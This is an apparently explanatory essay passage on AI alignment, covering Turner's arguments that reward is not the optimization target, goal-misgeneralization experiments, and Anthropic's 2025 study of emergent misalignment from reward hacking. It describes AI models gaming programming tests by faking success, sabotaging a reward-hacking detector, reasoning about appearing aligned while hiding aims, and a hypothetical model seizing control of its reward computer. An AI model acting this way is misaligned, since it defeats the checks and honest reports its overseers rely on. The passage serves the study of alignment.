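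Some researchers think the division is misleading. Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, made this case in two essays in 2022. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an agent does not necessarily come to want reward. In the usual algorithms, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward each time it puts away trash, training strengthens the computations that led it to do so. The robot may never form the goal of getting reward, just as a person who has never tried a drug may not crave it.

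The second essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, draws the practical conclusion. The usual plan is to find an objective that would be safe even if a system maximized it, then make the system want exactly that objective. Turner thought both steps were much harder than necessary. In his view, a reward is a tool for shaping a mind, and it doesn't have to match the goals that mind ends up with. Parents, for example, raise kind children without writing down a perfect formula for kindness and getting the children to maximize it.

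The second step has a further difficulty. Suppose a model's goal came to match its reward signal exactly, including how a computer calculates and stores it. The model would then have a strong incentive to seize control of that computer and give itself the highest possible reward. The result would be the wireheading that people worried about in 2016, even though inner alignment was perfect.

Critics also objected to Hubinger and colleagues' focus on internal search, since a system might competently pursue a bad goal without searching in their sense. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* still used the term mesa-optimizer, but its main concerns included any model that does well in training and competently pursues unwanted goals after deployment, whether or not it deceives anyone on purpose.

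Turner's objection is strong against the two-step plan, but the distinction is still useful. If a bad action would have earned a high reward, someone should repair the reward. Otherwise, repairing it is a waste of time. Turner's account also doesn't explain how to predict which goals a given reward will produce, a hard question that nobody has answered.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Experiments on learned goals came in 2021 and 2022. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

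They called this *goal misgeneralization*. Matuschak summarizes another of their tests in his reading notes, *Ngo et al. The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2023)*. An agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Training had more boxes than keys, so every key was useful, but the test had more keys than boxes. With ten keys and three boxes, for instance, an agent needs only three keys, but these agents tried to collect as many as they could. They had learned to value keys, a means to the reward, for their own sake, as people do with food.

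Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind added more cases in 2022. In one, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and collected penalties.

These experiments confirmed that a correct reward can produce the wrong behavior in a capable agent, but they didn't confirm the more specific claims of the 2019 paper. The researchers judged the agents mainly by what they did, and an agent could run to the right-hand end of a level by habit, without planning. None of the agents had any reason to deceive its trainers. The loopholes were easy to close once someone knew about them, much like those in the old collections of gamed objectives.

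### When cheating spreads to other behavior

Until late 2025, researchers mostly studied wrong rewards and wrong goals separately. That November, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues) connected the two by testing whether a model that learns to exploit a faulty reward also becomes worse in ways that nobody rewarded.

The researchers trained an existing language model further on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick is to make the program exit early with the code that means "success", so the tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones that were vulnerable to such tricks. They didn't train the model to do anything else wrong.

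Around the time the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on all of the researchers' misalignment tests. In one test, the model had to help write a program for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, and the detectors it produced were 65 percent as effective as those from a normal model. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

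The cheating is a clear case of reward misspecification because it earned full reward. The sabotage earned none in training, so by the same test it is a failure in what the model learned, though in this case the cheating led to it.

Ordinary training on human feedback didn't fully correct the misalignment. The model behaved well in conversations like those it had trained on but remained misaligned in many tasks where it acted as an agent. This is worrying for anyone who relies on conversation to check a model, and it looks a little like the agent that goes to corner A only when it matters. But the training may have taught good behavior for one kind of situation and not for another, so the result doesn't show that the model was hiding a goal to protect it.

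Another remedy, which the researchers called *inoculation prompting*, worked much better. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and that training it to cheat strengthened those other traits only when cheating was against instructions.

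This favors Turner's view that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. The programming tasks, the scoring and the cheating were nearly the same in both cases, but one sentence of context changed what the model learned from them. A designer who looked only at the reward function could not have predicted the difference. Better scoring would still have helped, because a model that is never rewarded for cheating has no rewarded cheating to generalize from.

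The study doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks in advance and picked tasks where they worked. But the tasks came from real training, and their scoring had the ordinary kind of faults that people had been collecting since the boat race. In 2016, engineers could treat such a fault as a local problem and fix it when they noticed it. If a model has already learned to be a worse agent in general by then, fixing the scoring may not undo it.
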